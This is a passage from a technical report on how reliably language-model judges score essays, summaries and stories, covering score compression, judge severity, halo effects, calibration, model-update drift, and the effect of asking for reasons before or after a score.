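| Official answer only | 0.888 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 68% |

The last column is the median for the five questions whose answers clearly differed in quality. Removing the criteria and levels made almost no difference. Removing the official answer as well made the judges disagree more and raised the scores by 0.074 of full marks, or about 0.7 points out of 10. Scores were already high, at about 0.87 of full marks over all 24 questions, so an increase of this size closes much of the gap between them and full marks.

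The effect depended on whether the judges could work out the answer themselves. The spread stayed at 108% for a mathematics question and 102% for a civics question, but fell to 30–36% for questions that the judges could only check against the official answer. Reasoning effort also mattered more without the official answer. With the full rubric, it changed a judge's average score by at most 0.006 of full marks. Without the official answer, the low-effort Luna judge's scores moved further from the full-rubric consensus than the high-effort Luna judge's scores did (0.143 against 0.114).

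A research report or a story usually has no official answer, which was the part that accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect. The examination's writing tasks are closer to these texts, since the examining boards publish no official answers for them either. The rubric for one of these tasks had 26 levels. With or without the full rubric, the six models' essay scores differed by at most 0.04 of full marks. Only three of the twelve questions were writing tasks, but their results give no sign that more detailed level descriptions would spread the scores.

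The examples that helped GPT-5 with the clock drawings are a more promising remedy, but they need to cover the whole scale because Li and colleagues found that a single scored example can pull a judge's scores towards that example's score. For long reports, a full set of examples would make every prompt much longer.

### When a narrow spread is correct

Lin points out that the six models' essays may have scored alike because they were equally good, and that only human raters could settle the question.

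Another of Lin's results shows that a low ICC can't establish whether judges missed real differences between answers or there were none to find. For six questions with little or no published scoring guidance, most of them writing tasks, the ICC was only 0.466. Yet the gap between the highest and lowest scores for the same answer averaged 0.080 of full marks, about the same as for the questions with detailed rubrics. The ICC was low because the answers' average scores varied little, with a standard deviation of only 0.043, compared with 0.22 or more elsewhere.

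In *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, scored five traits of 48 practice essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, from 0 to 6. Its scores clustered near the middle, while the human scores for the same essays covered the full range, so the judge was underusing the ends of the scale. The test's publisher had released the essays as scored samples with commentaries, and probably chose them to illustrate different levels. However, the official scores were for whole essays, and the researchers assigned the human trait scores themselves.

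The bunching also affected the overall score. Averaging Gemma's five trait scores gave a kappa of about 0.72 with the official scores. Using a further call to choose an overall score from the trait scores and comments raised the kappa to 0.81. Jordan and colleagues found the same advantage for three other models. Computing an overall score from the dimension scores with fixed weights keeps it consistent with them but also carries over their bunching.

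Even when human scores spread more than a judge's, part of the difference may be noise, because random error makes individual ratings vary more than the quality of the texts does. On ELLIPSE, where real differences account for about half of the variance in one rater's scores, the real standard deviation is about 71% of the observed one. A judge whose scores spread 71% as much as one rater's could therefore be exactly right. The average of several raters is a better standard, because averaging removes some of the noise.

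Compression can also be a reasonable response to uncertainty. A judge that can barely tell good texts from bad ones will have a smaller average squared error if it stays near the middle. Telling that judge to use the full scale would only add noise, because the instruction wouldn't help it see the differences between texts.

Human scores can also fall in too narrow a range. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 20 mathematics and science teachers scored classroom activities from three AI systems on an 11-point rubric. The averages were 10.05, 9.55 and 9.05, and the differences in total score were not significant on the main statistical test (p = 0.083). But in their written comments, the teachers strongly preferred the activities from the highest-scoring system, calling them more creative and more ready for the classroom.

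The rubric covered matters such as alignment with the learning objectives but not creativity, and the average scores were so high that they left little room to reward a better activity. If a judge had also scored the three systems alike, it would have agreed with the teachers' scores and looked accurate, even though the teachers could tell the activities apart. Asking people which of two texts is better, as well as how good each one is, would help expose this false agreement.

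## Twelve models grading 2,377 student essays

Human scores like those teachers' also contain errors, and having two people score the same texts independently lets a developer estimate how large those errors are. Such double scores are rare for reports and stories but common for student essays, so essays are useful for testing judges even if the developer isn't interested in grading them.

In August 2026, Sunkavalli had twelve models grade 2,377 essays and checked their scores for the classical rater errors. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the scores. Several predictions failed, and the paper reports those failures in full.

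### The essays, the scales and the prompt

Of the essays, 977 are practice answers in Portuguese for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination. ENEM essays are scored on five competencies, each worth 0 to 200 points in steps of 40, for a total of 0 to 1000. Evaluators at online practice platforms gave the human scores. Each essay has only one set of scores, with no record of who gave them, so the scores can't be used to measure how much two people would differ.

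The other 1,400 essays are in English and come from ASAP, a collection released for a competition in 2012. Two trained raters scored each one independently. Sunkavalli took 350 essays from each of four sets, which have different tasks and scales. In the main test, the judges gave each essay one overall score.

The ENEM task is fairly close to the format this report covers. The judges scored five qualities in one answer, though on six levels instead of ten. They had to reply in compact JSON of at most 100 tokens, which Sunkavalli notes rules out giving a reason before the scores. A short sentence might have fitted after them, but the paper doesn't mention asking for a reason, so the results describe scores given without one.

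The panel consisted of six Claude models, three Amazon Nova models, two Llama models and Qwen3-32B. None of them is among the strongest models today. Each scored every essay three times at a temperature of 0.7, except Claude Sonnet 4, which became unavailable before the English essays were scored. The whole study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

### Many-facet Rasch measurement

When people grade essays, each rater usually marks only some of them, so a rater's low average may mean that the rater is strict or that the essays were weak. Many-facet Rasch measurement estimates rater strictness and essay quality separately. A facet is anything that systematically affects the scores. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), an introduction to the method by Thomas Eckes, gives the example of a spoken interview, whose facets are the candidate, the task, the interviewer,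 the criterion and the rater.

Sunkavalli's version of the model is

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ(k)

P(k) is the probability that the judge gives score level k, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the level just below. The terms on the right are:

- θ, the quality of the essay
- α, the severity of the judge
- δ, the difficulty of the competency
- ρ, the effect of the repetition, in case one round of scoring was harsher than another
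- τ(k), the threshold for level k, which is high if that step up the scale is hard to achieve

If a rater with zero severity has log-odds of 0.5 for a 160 over a 120, it chooses the 160 in 62% of the cases where it gives one of those two scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had a severity of 1.83 relative to the human scores, so its log-odds would be −1.33 and it would choose the 160 in 21% of such cases.

Every judge scored every essay, so simple averages can also be used to rank the judges by severity, and they give exactly the same order as the statistical model. This check matters because the model fits the data poorly. It assumes that a judge's five scores for an essay are independent once the terms above are known. The fit statistics should be near 1 but ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, which means the scores were more predictable than the model predicts, a sign of halo.

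Thresholds can also show whether the levels of a scale work. If the threshold for a 4 is lower than the threshold for a 3, then 3 is never the most likely score, whatever the quality of the text. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found this problem when nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated social media comments for signs of hate speech. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds for the five possible responses were in no consistent order. Yet the models agreed well on violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758.

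Human raters had already struggled with the five responses on genocide, so the questions may be part of the problem. The result is still a good example of the warning in *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) that raters can agree closely with each other and still be inaccurate. Gaps like the missing 5 in GPT-4's consistency scores could produce disordered thresholds on a ten-point scale too.

### Similar correlations, very different scores

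The table gives the results for the ENEM essays. The difference is the judge's average total minus the average human total, and the error is the root mean square error, which weights large errors more heavily than the mean absolute error does.

| Judge | Difference from human total | Correlation with human total | Weighted kappa | Error | Residual halo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 183 | 0.38 |
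| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 165 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 165 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-32B | −55 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 166 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 170 | 0.15 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 167 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 186 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 204 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 210 | 0.19 |
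| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 216 | 0.22 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 216 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 243 | 0.20 |

The most lenient and most severe judges differ by 219 points on average, or about 2 points on a 1-to-10 scale. Their correlations with the human totals are 0.50 and 0.53, and all twelve judges fall between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing between the two by correlation would slightly prefer Claude Opus 4.6, even though its scores average 147 points below the human totals.

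The human totals have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human total would produce an error of about 180. Only five of the twelve judges did better than that.

The platform scores may be lenient, in which case the judges were less severe than they appear. But lenient platform scores can't explain why the judges differed from each other. On the ASAP essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. A range over eleven judges is expected to be wider than the gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was 8 to 15 times the raters'.

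A judge's severity can change with the essay set, the rubric's wording and the score format. Llama 3.3 was slightly lenient on ENEM but scored the ASAP essays too low by an average of 19% of the scale. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order of severity (tau = 0.89), but rewording the English one changed the order more (tau = 0.56). Asking for one ENEM score from 0 to 1000 instead of five competency scores also changed severity, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. An offset measured with one rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

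Sunkavalli expected correcting for severity to change which judges agreed best with people. The correction reordered some pairs, but the largest such change in weighted kappa was 0.029, and chance alone could produce changes of up to 0.107. This test therefore doesn't show that severity misleads developers who choose judges by kappa.

### Where the variation comes from

Because every judge scored every ENEM essay three times, Sunkavalli could divide the variation in the total scores among its sources.

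| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Severity of the judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| A judge's particular view of an essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeating the same call | 1,877 | 7.8% |
| Topic of the essay | 836 | 3.5% |
| A judge's particular view of a topic | 245 | 1.0% |

A developer who uses the same judge throughout can ignore the second row when comparing essays. The essays then account for about 72% of the variation within a topic (13,716 / (13,716 + 3,471 + 1,877)). The first row contains everything the judges agree about, including mistakes they share, so this doesn't mean the scores are 72% accurate.

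The shares also depend on how the essays were sampled. Sunkavalli drew them from separate bands of human totals, and notes that an ordinary sample would probably have made the first row larger and the judges' share smaller. Reports from several competent systems would probably do the opposite, because they differ less in quality.

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, broke down the variation in essay scores in a similar way but found a different pattern in severity. Their human raters differed more in average strictness than their AI raters did. With two writing tasks and two raters, the AI scores were still less reliable (0.71, compared with 0.81 for the human scores) because they varied more with the particular combination of student, task and rater. How much judges differ in severity evidently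 depends on which ones are in the panel, and Sunkavalli's came from four companies.

### Compression and regression to the mean

On the ENEM essays, the judges' totals averaged 62 points above the human totals for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. This pattern is consistent with severe compression, of the kind that the slopes for learner essays and the clock drawings suggested, but it could also arise solely because Sunkavalli sorted the essays into fifths by their human scores.

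Because of regression to the mean, even a perfectly accurate judge's averages would differ from the human averages in the top and bottom fifths. Some essays reach the top fifth because the evaluator was generous. The judge would score those essays lower, so its average for the top fifth would be below the human average. In the bottom fifth, where evaluators scored some essays too low, its average would be above the human average.

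A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If human totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 180 points, the top fifth averages about 250 points above the mean. With a reliability of 0.7, about 30% of that, or 76 points, is luck. A perfect judge would then seem 76 points too severe at the top and 76 points too lenient at the bottom, a gap of about 150 points, compared with the observed gap of 278.

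The reliability of the ENEM scores is unknown. The two ASAP raters' scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the set, and reliabilities in that range would produce a gap of roughly 115 to 190 points even without compression.

Sunkavalli used the second ASAP rater for a better test, grouping the essays by the first rater's score and then measuring how far each judge's score was from the second rater's. The first rater's random error affects which group an essay falls into but not the second rater's score. A judge that doesn't compress its scores should therefore be equally far from the second rater in every group.

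| ASAP set | How the judges' scores changed relative to the second rater's, from weak to strong essays | Median change | Range of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fell for all 11 judges | −0.72 | 5 |
| 2 | No consistent change | | |
| 7 | Fell for all 11 judges | −3.28 | 12 |
| 8 | Rose | +2.04 | 25 |

Compression therefore remained under this test on two sets, disappeared on one and reversed on one. To check the method, Sunkavalli calculated the same slope for the first rater against the second. That slope was positive on sets 1 and 7, so the method doesn't produce negative slopes by itself.

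Set 8 consists of long narratives and is the closest of the four to the texts this report is about. The judges did unusually well on it: the best judge's scores correlated with one human rater's at 0.69, while the second human rater's correlated at 0.62. The second rater may have compressed the scores on this set more than the judges did, which would make the judges' scores look spread out by comparison. One set of this type is not enough to conclude that judges use the scale well on long texts, but the result does show that judges that compress scores on one kind of essay may not do so on another.

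### A halo result that reversed

Sunkavalli measured halo from residuals, which are the actual scores minus the scores predicted by the Rasch model. The model predicts each competency score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the other terms. If a judge that scores an essay higher than predicted on one competency tends to do the same on the others, the residuals correlate. The last column in the table of judges is the average of the ten pairwise correlations between the five competencies.

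The average over all judges was 0.264. Sunkavalli calculated the same statistic for the trained raters who had scored several traits of each essay in ASAP sets 7 and 8. It was between 0.00 and 0.07 on set 7 and 0.26 on set 8, with a pooled value of 0.148. The judges' average exceeded the pooled human value by 0.116, and the pre-registered test required a difference of more than 0.10.

That comparison mixed Portuguese essays with English ones, and ENEM's competencies with ASAP's traits. So after seeing the result, Sunkavalli had eleven judges score the traits of the ASAP essays and fitted one model per set to the judges' and raters' scores together.

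| | Judges, range | Judges, median | First human rater | Second human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

In the matched comparison, the human raters seem to show more halo than the judges. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that judges show more halo than trained raters, but considers the question open until someone repeats the comparison with a pre-registered plan. Sunkavalli also acknowledges that a clean failure of the original prediction might not have prompted this extra check.

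The human raters' scores were the same in both analyses, yet their residual halo rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59. This is probably because the statistical model included eleven judges and only two people, so its estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflects the judges' opinion. A person who thinks more highly of the essay than the judges do will have positive residuals on every trait, which counts as halo even if the person considered each trait carefully. The matched comparison may therefore be unfair to people, just as the original may have been unfair to the judges.

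Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, propose testing whether a judge picks out the same relative strengths and weaknesses in each language learner's writing as people do. They do this because a judge's scores can correlate well with people's on every quality simply because good writers tend to be good at everything. For a long report, the equivalent test would be whether a judge that gives 8 for coherence and 6 for depth is right that depth is weaker.

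### Separate calls for each quality

GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores for news summaries correlated at 0.979 when it gave them in one answer. To test whether separate answers would reduce the halo effect, Sunkavalli had the six cheaper judges rescore 125 ENEM essays, with one competency per call. The median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges.

About half of the halo therefore seems to come from putting the scores in the same answer. The rest may come from an overall impression that the judge forms again in each call. Some of the reduction could be noise. At a temperature of 0.7, each separate call has its own random error, while in a joint answer a score that happens to be high can pull up the ones after it. Sunkavalli didn't test whether the separate scores were closer to the human ones.

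In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) did measure accuracy and found no general benefit from splitting up a rubric. They tested five models, now fairly old, on texts that experts had graded. In criteria decomposition, another model broke the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and software then combined the subscores into an overall score. The table gives the average error as a share of the scale, for 235 school essays and for 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

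| Judge | Essays, single rubric | Essays, split criteria | HarmBench, single rubric | HarmBench, split criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 |

Splitting increased the error in all ten comparisons, though hardly at all for GPT-4.1 on essays. Part of the increase may come from how the subscores were combined. The researchers chose the weights to fit a small set of artificial examples that models had written and graded. For the essays, structure and coherence got 49% of the weight and language only 8%, and real graders may well weigh them differently. The researchers suspect that the method fitted the artificial examples too closely.

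Another method in the study is closer to Sunkavalli's separate calls. The judge scored each item on a checklist 0 or 1 in a separate call, and the software added up the scores. On 48 answers to specialised biology questions, this reduced the error for the three smaller models, most of all for Claude 3.5 Haiku (from 0.263 to 0.155), but slightly increased it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. On a second biology benchmark, it increased the error for all five models.

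These results don't contradict Sunkavalli's, because Dev and colleagues measured the accuracy of a single overall score. Four scores can become more distinct without their total becoming more accurate, and the results on ELLIPSE's learner essays gave no reason to expect better accuracy from separate calls either. Anyone who uses separate calls to learn whether a system's reports lack depth or clarity should still check the differences between the judge's scores for those qualities against human scores.

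One judge in the RAND study, Prometheus, gives a one-sentence reason before its score. Prometheus is an open model trained for grading, and its prompt calls for detailed feedback but limits it to one sentence. Its error on the essays was 0.286, about twice that of the other judges. The researchers attribute this mainly to the older model it was built from. The study has no version of Prometheus that omits the sentence, so the effect of giving a reason is unknown.

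### Repeating the score and correcting it

A judge that scores the same essay twice gives similar answers. Sunkavalli measured this with a reliability coefficient for the average of k calls:

φ(k) = essay variance / (essay variance + repetition variance / k)

Nine of the twelve judges reached 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two calls. Much of the remaining variation came from the temperature setting. At temperature 0, the cheaper judges reached 0.90 to 1.00 with a single call, and their severity hardly changed.

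Averaging more calls would improve the scores little, because variation between repeated calls accounts for only 7.8% of the total variance. Even with three calls averaged, the best judge predicted a trained rater's scores less accurately than the other rater did on three of the four ASAP sets. On set 7, the best judge's error was 3.54 points, compared with 1.88 for the human rater. A judge did slightly better only on set 8, with an error of 2.63 points compared with 2.74.

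Calibration had a larger effect. It corrects a judge's scores using essays that people have already scored. Sunkavalli estimated corrections on up to 100 ENEM essays and tested them on 400 others.

| Correction | Essays used | Average error of the judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Add a constant | 10 | 167 |
| Add a constant | 30 | 162 |
| Add a constant | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
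| Match the distribution of human scores | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays were enough to get most of the improvement that adding a constant can give. The straight line did slightly better, but the difference is too small to be sure of.

Sunkavalli attributes the poor result in the last row to overfitting. A simpler explanation is the judges' modest correlation with the human totals, which averages about 0.515. At that correlation, and with a standard deviation of 180, the best possible straight line has an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.515²), or about 154. A correction that gives the judge's scores the same mean and spread as the human scores has an error of 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)), or about 177. Both figures almost exactly match Sunkavalli's results. Stretching a judge's scores to match the spread of human scores also stretches the judge's mistakes, so scores with a more realistic distribution can have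 larger errors on individual texts.

None of these corrections brings the error near zero, and part of the remaining error comes from the human scores. If those scores have a reliability between 0.62 and 0.77, even a perfect judge would have an error of about 85 to 110 points.

The effect on pass/fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed by their human totals but failed by Nova Lite's. Adding a constant, estimated from 100 essays, to Nova Lite's scores reduced this to 10%, but 16% of all essays then passed despite failing by their human totals. Sunkavalli considers none of the judges fit to make such decisions alone.

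### When the provider updates the model

The panel included five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model from the same provider. Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which an update changes a judge's severity but not its agreement with people.

| Change of model | Change in average ENEM total | Change in weighted kappa, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
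| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Severity changed in all five cases, and the drift showed up in kappa in four of them. Kappa rose when the newer model's average moved closer to the human average and fell when it moved away. Kappa didn't change in the fifth case because Llama 3.3 was 30 points too lenient and Llama 4 was 40 points too severe, so both were about equally far from the human average.

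Neither severity nor agreement consistently rose or fell with newer models. If a developer switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 halfway through a project, the same essays would score 133 points lower, or about 1.2 points on a 1-to-10 scale. Calibrating each version separately on 100 human-scored essays removes this false decline on average, with a typical error of about 7 points.

Detecting such a change doesn't require human scores. In simulations, rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected each of four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change between the Opus versions took about 100 essays. The comparison only works if the old version is still available or its scores are on file. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English parts of the study, when the provider restricted it as a legacy model.

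### Which summaries are hard to judge

The Rasch model can also show whether people and language models have trouble with the same texts. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on the SummEval news summaries. Seventeen small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, scored the four qualities from 1 to 5, one quality per prompt, and returned only the number. The researchers fitted one Rasch model to these scores and another to those of eight human raters, three of them experts.

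They then calculated what they call residual hardness, which is the average absolute difference between the actual scores and the Rasch model's predicted scores for each quality of each summary.

| Comparison | Correlation for quality of the summaries | Correlation for residual hardness |
|---|---|---|
| All people and all 17 models (Pearson) | 0.372 | 0.145 |
| All people and all 17 models (Spearman) | 0.371 | 0.089 |
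| Experts and the seven larger models (Spearman) | 0.688 | 0.092 |

The larger models ranked the summaries much as the experts did, but the two groups mostly had large residuals on different summaries. With the median as the dividing line, 74.7% of the consistency scores counted as hard for the models and 50.8% for people. Fewer of the coherence scores counted as hard for the models (34.8%) than for people (57.3%).

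Some of these cases may not really be hard, because the Rasch model uses a single quality value to account for all four of a summary's scores. A summary made of sentences copied from the article can be factually perfect but badly organised, and a judge that correctly gives it a 5 for consistency will have a large residual. Copied summaries had a higher share of hard cases for the models than for people (51.8% against 38.9%). Large residuals were also much less closely tied to disagreement among the models than to disagreement among people. Random error in the residuals would also lower the correlations, especially with only three experts.

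Cong and colleagues suggest sending the cases that are easy for people but hard for models to human reviewers. Features such as the summary's wording and length predicted those cases only moderately well. Their best general classifier ranked such a case above one of the others 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

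## Asking ChatGPT for its reasons before or after the score

The RAND study did not establish whether Prometheus's one-sentence reasons affected its scores. The usual view is that such reasons help. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of judging methods, states that explanations make the results more accurate and closer to human judgements. Chiang and Lee (2023) tested this directly in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* and reached the same conclusion, although their data could be interpreted differently.

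### Four ways of asking for a score

Chiang and Lee used a mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It is now only of historical interest, but it suits this question. It didn't reason privately before answering, so a score at the start of its answer came before any reasoning.

The texts were the 1,600 SummEval summaries and 360 replies from Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations in which each reply is supposed to use a given fact. GPT-3.5 scored one quality per prompt, from 1 to 5 for the summaries and mostly from 1 to 3 for the replies. Chiang and Lee drew 20 answers for each score at a temperature of 1 and averaged them, so a developer who makes a single call should expect lower correlations.

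They kept the task description and criteria the same and changed only the end of the prompt:

- Number only: a form marked "scores ONLY".
- Free answer: a question, such as how coherent the summary is on a scale of 1 to 5, with no restriction on the reply.
- Score-first: a rating, then an explanation on the next line.
- Reason-first: an analysis "as concise as possible", then a rating.

The table gives Pearson correlations with the human ratings of the summaries.

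| Form of answer | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.347 |
| Free answer | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.434 |
| Score-first | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.498 |
| Reason-first | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.524 |

When GPT-3.5 rates coherence with only a number, its scores share 12% of their variance with the human ratings. That rises to 31% when it gives the score and then its reasons, and to 40% when it gives its reasons first. Chiang and Lee recommended always asking for an explanation or analysis.

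They found neither order significantly better overall, but the order does seem to matter for individual qualities. Asking for the reason first did better on coherence, and asking for the score first did better on relevance. By a rough calculation with the significance test they used elsewhere in the paper, both leads are unlikely to be due to chance. Both persisted when they lowered the temperature to 0.7 and 0.3. Nobody has explained why relevance and coherence differ in this way.

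Chiang and Lee also noticed that a reason-first judge follows the rubric more closely. An earlier prompt for fluency used a 1-to-3 scale and different criteria from the human raters'. With that prompt, the reason-first scores correlated significantly less well with the human ratings. Writing an analysis probably makes a judge apply whatever criteria it is given, so it can improve validity only if those criteria are right.

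### How a later explanation could change an earlier score

In Chiang and Lee's experiments, ChatGPT's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.498 on average when it gave a score and then explained it, compared with 0.347 when it gave only a score. An explanation written after the score can't change it, so the difference must come from the prompt's request for an explanation.

Their explanation is that a model that has to justify its score tends to choose one that is easy to justify, and that scores close to the human ones are easier to justify. This is possible because the network's internal state when it gives the score can reflect what it is about to write. They didn't test this explanation, but one could do so by supplying each possible score in turn and measuring how readily the model produces a sound justification for it.

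The gain may have nothing to do with the request for a reason, because any change of wording can move the scores. The free answers are good evidence for this. Chiang and Lee expected GPT-3.5 to justify its ratings when it could reply freely, but it mostly gave just a number. The free answers still achieved more than half of the average gain from score-first, and they did at least as well as score-first on consistency and fluency. The words "scores ONLY" may have made the scores worse, in which case almost any replacement would have helped.

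The conversations fit the rival explanation even better. Averaged over the four qualities, the correlation was 0.44 for a number only and 0.54 for both free answers and score-first. Chiang and Lee also computed the correlations within each conversation and averaged those, which gave 0.56 for a number only, 0.63 for free answers and 0.62 for score-first. By this method, the number-only scores were actually better than the score-first ones for coherence and engagingness. (The reason-first correlations are identical in the two sets of results, although all the others differ. One set is probably a copying error, so they are left out here.)

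The exception is relevance on the summaries, where free answers did slightly worse than a number only (0.324 against 0.353), while score-first reached 0.509. So the change from a form to a question can't explain everything, although some other feature of the score-first wording might.

GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to wording unrelated to reasons. When it was asked for only a number, adding a list of evaluation steps, which mostly paraphrased the criteria, raised the correlation for coherence from 0.344 to 0.450 but lowered the one for fluency from 0.361 to 0.319. With these steps included, opening the prompt with a description of a helpful, polite and honest assistant lowered the coherence correlation to 0.325. When the model was asked for a score followed by reasons, the same opening raised the correlation slightly, from 0.557 to 0.596. The tests with added openings averaged five answers per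 score instead of 20, but Chiang and Lee found that this made little difference.

They took this as evidence that asking for an explanation makes a judge more robust, and asking for one did beat the number-only form in every variation they tried. But one of those checks is doubtful, because the score-first results for a prompt that casts the model as a human evaluator match the results for a temperature of 0.7 to three decimal places on all four qualities.

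### Small rewordings and larger changes

Ordinary variation in phrasing is not enough to explain the gain from asking for a reason on SummEval, unless GPT-3.5 was much more sensitive to wording than the judges in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). That paper compared the usual prompts with paraphrases on three datasets, including Topical-Chat. The correlations with human judgements differed by only 0.00 to 0.02, far less than the gain on SummEval, and no paraphrase was best on all three datasets.

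Individual verdicts can change more than correlations do. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching between two supposedly equivalent prompts changed which of two answers the judge usually preferred in 5 of 20 cases. But one of the prompts contained step-by-step instructions, so the two differed in more than style. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that such comparisons also have to account for ordinary variation between runs. Chiang and Lee largely remove this variation by averaging 20 answers.

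*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* distinguishes small edits to a prompt, such as synonyms, from changes to its structure, and treats a restructured prompt as, in effect, a new measuring instrument. Asking for a different form of answer is a structural change, so a more plausible version of the rival explanation is that the form of the answer matters, whether or not it includes a justification. Chiang and Lee did not test this, but a researcher could do so by asking for a number followed by some other text, such as a list of the people named in the article. If the scores improved just as much, the need to justify them would not be the cause.

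### The same requests on a 1-to-10 scale

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, compared the same orders on a scale from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The judges scored 25 sets of four to six conversations written by a language model, each set with at least one known problem, such as repetition or a contradiction. The judges were two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including the version of GPT-3.5 that Chiang and Lee had used. One prompt described the fields of the answer, and another gave a sample answer with a score of 5.

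| Judge | How the prompt specified the answer | Number only | Score-first | Reason-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | Description | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | Sample answer | 4.51 | 5.49 | 7.66 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Description | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Description | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Sample answer | 8.18 | 7.55 | 7.39 |

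Asking for a reason after the score raised the average by 0.13 to 0.98 points in four rows and lowered it by 0.63 in the last. For the later GPT-4, the direction of the change depended on how the prompt specified the answer. Sensitivity to the form of the prompt could produce this reversal, but a general tendency to choose scores that are easier to defend would not obviously do so.

Putting the reason first had a larger effect on both versions of GPT-3.5 and on the earlier GPT-4, raising their averages in the table by a further 1.1 to 2.2 points. The description asked the judge to "point out the issues", and a judge that has just listed several faults will naturally give a harsher score. The prompt also contained special rules, such as one to give more weight to the number of issues than to their impact. In a test on one set of conversations, removing the rules lowered most of the scores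 and reduced the differences between the formats.

Chen and colleagues suggest that reason-first scoring may reflect a more comprehensive understanding of the task. They can't show this from their results because they deliberately did not compare the scores with human ratings, so an average of 5.34 could be closer to the truth than 3.26 or further from it. Based on the table, a developer who adds or moves the reason halfway through a project could change the average by as much as if they had switched to another model.

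### Stories of up to a thousand words

The summaries and replies in these experiments were short. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) tested stories of roughly 500 to 1,000 words, which are longer but still much shorter than a typical research report. GPT-3.5 and three small open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters scored 1,056 stories from 1 to 5 for relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. Each call covered one quality, and the researchers repeated it three times.

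They used four prompts. The first asked for a rating. The second was identical except that it added "explain your answer", so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of asking for an explanation. The third also included a description of each level, and the fourth instead included a human-written story for reference. The prompts end with the word "Rating:", and the sample answer in the paper gives the score before the explanation, so the score mostly came first.

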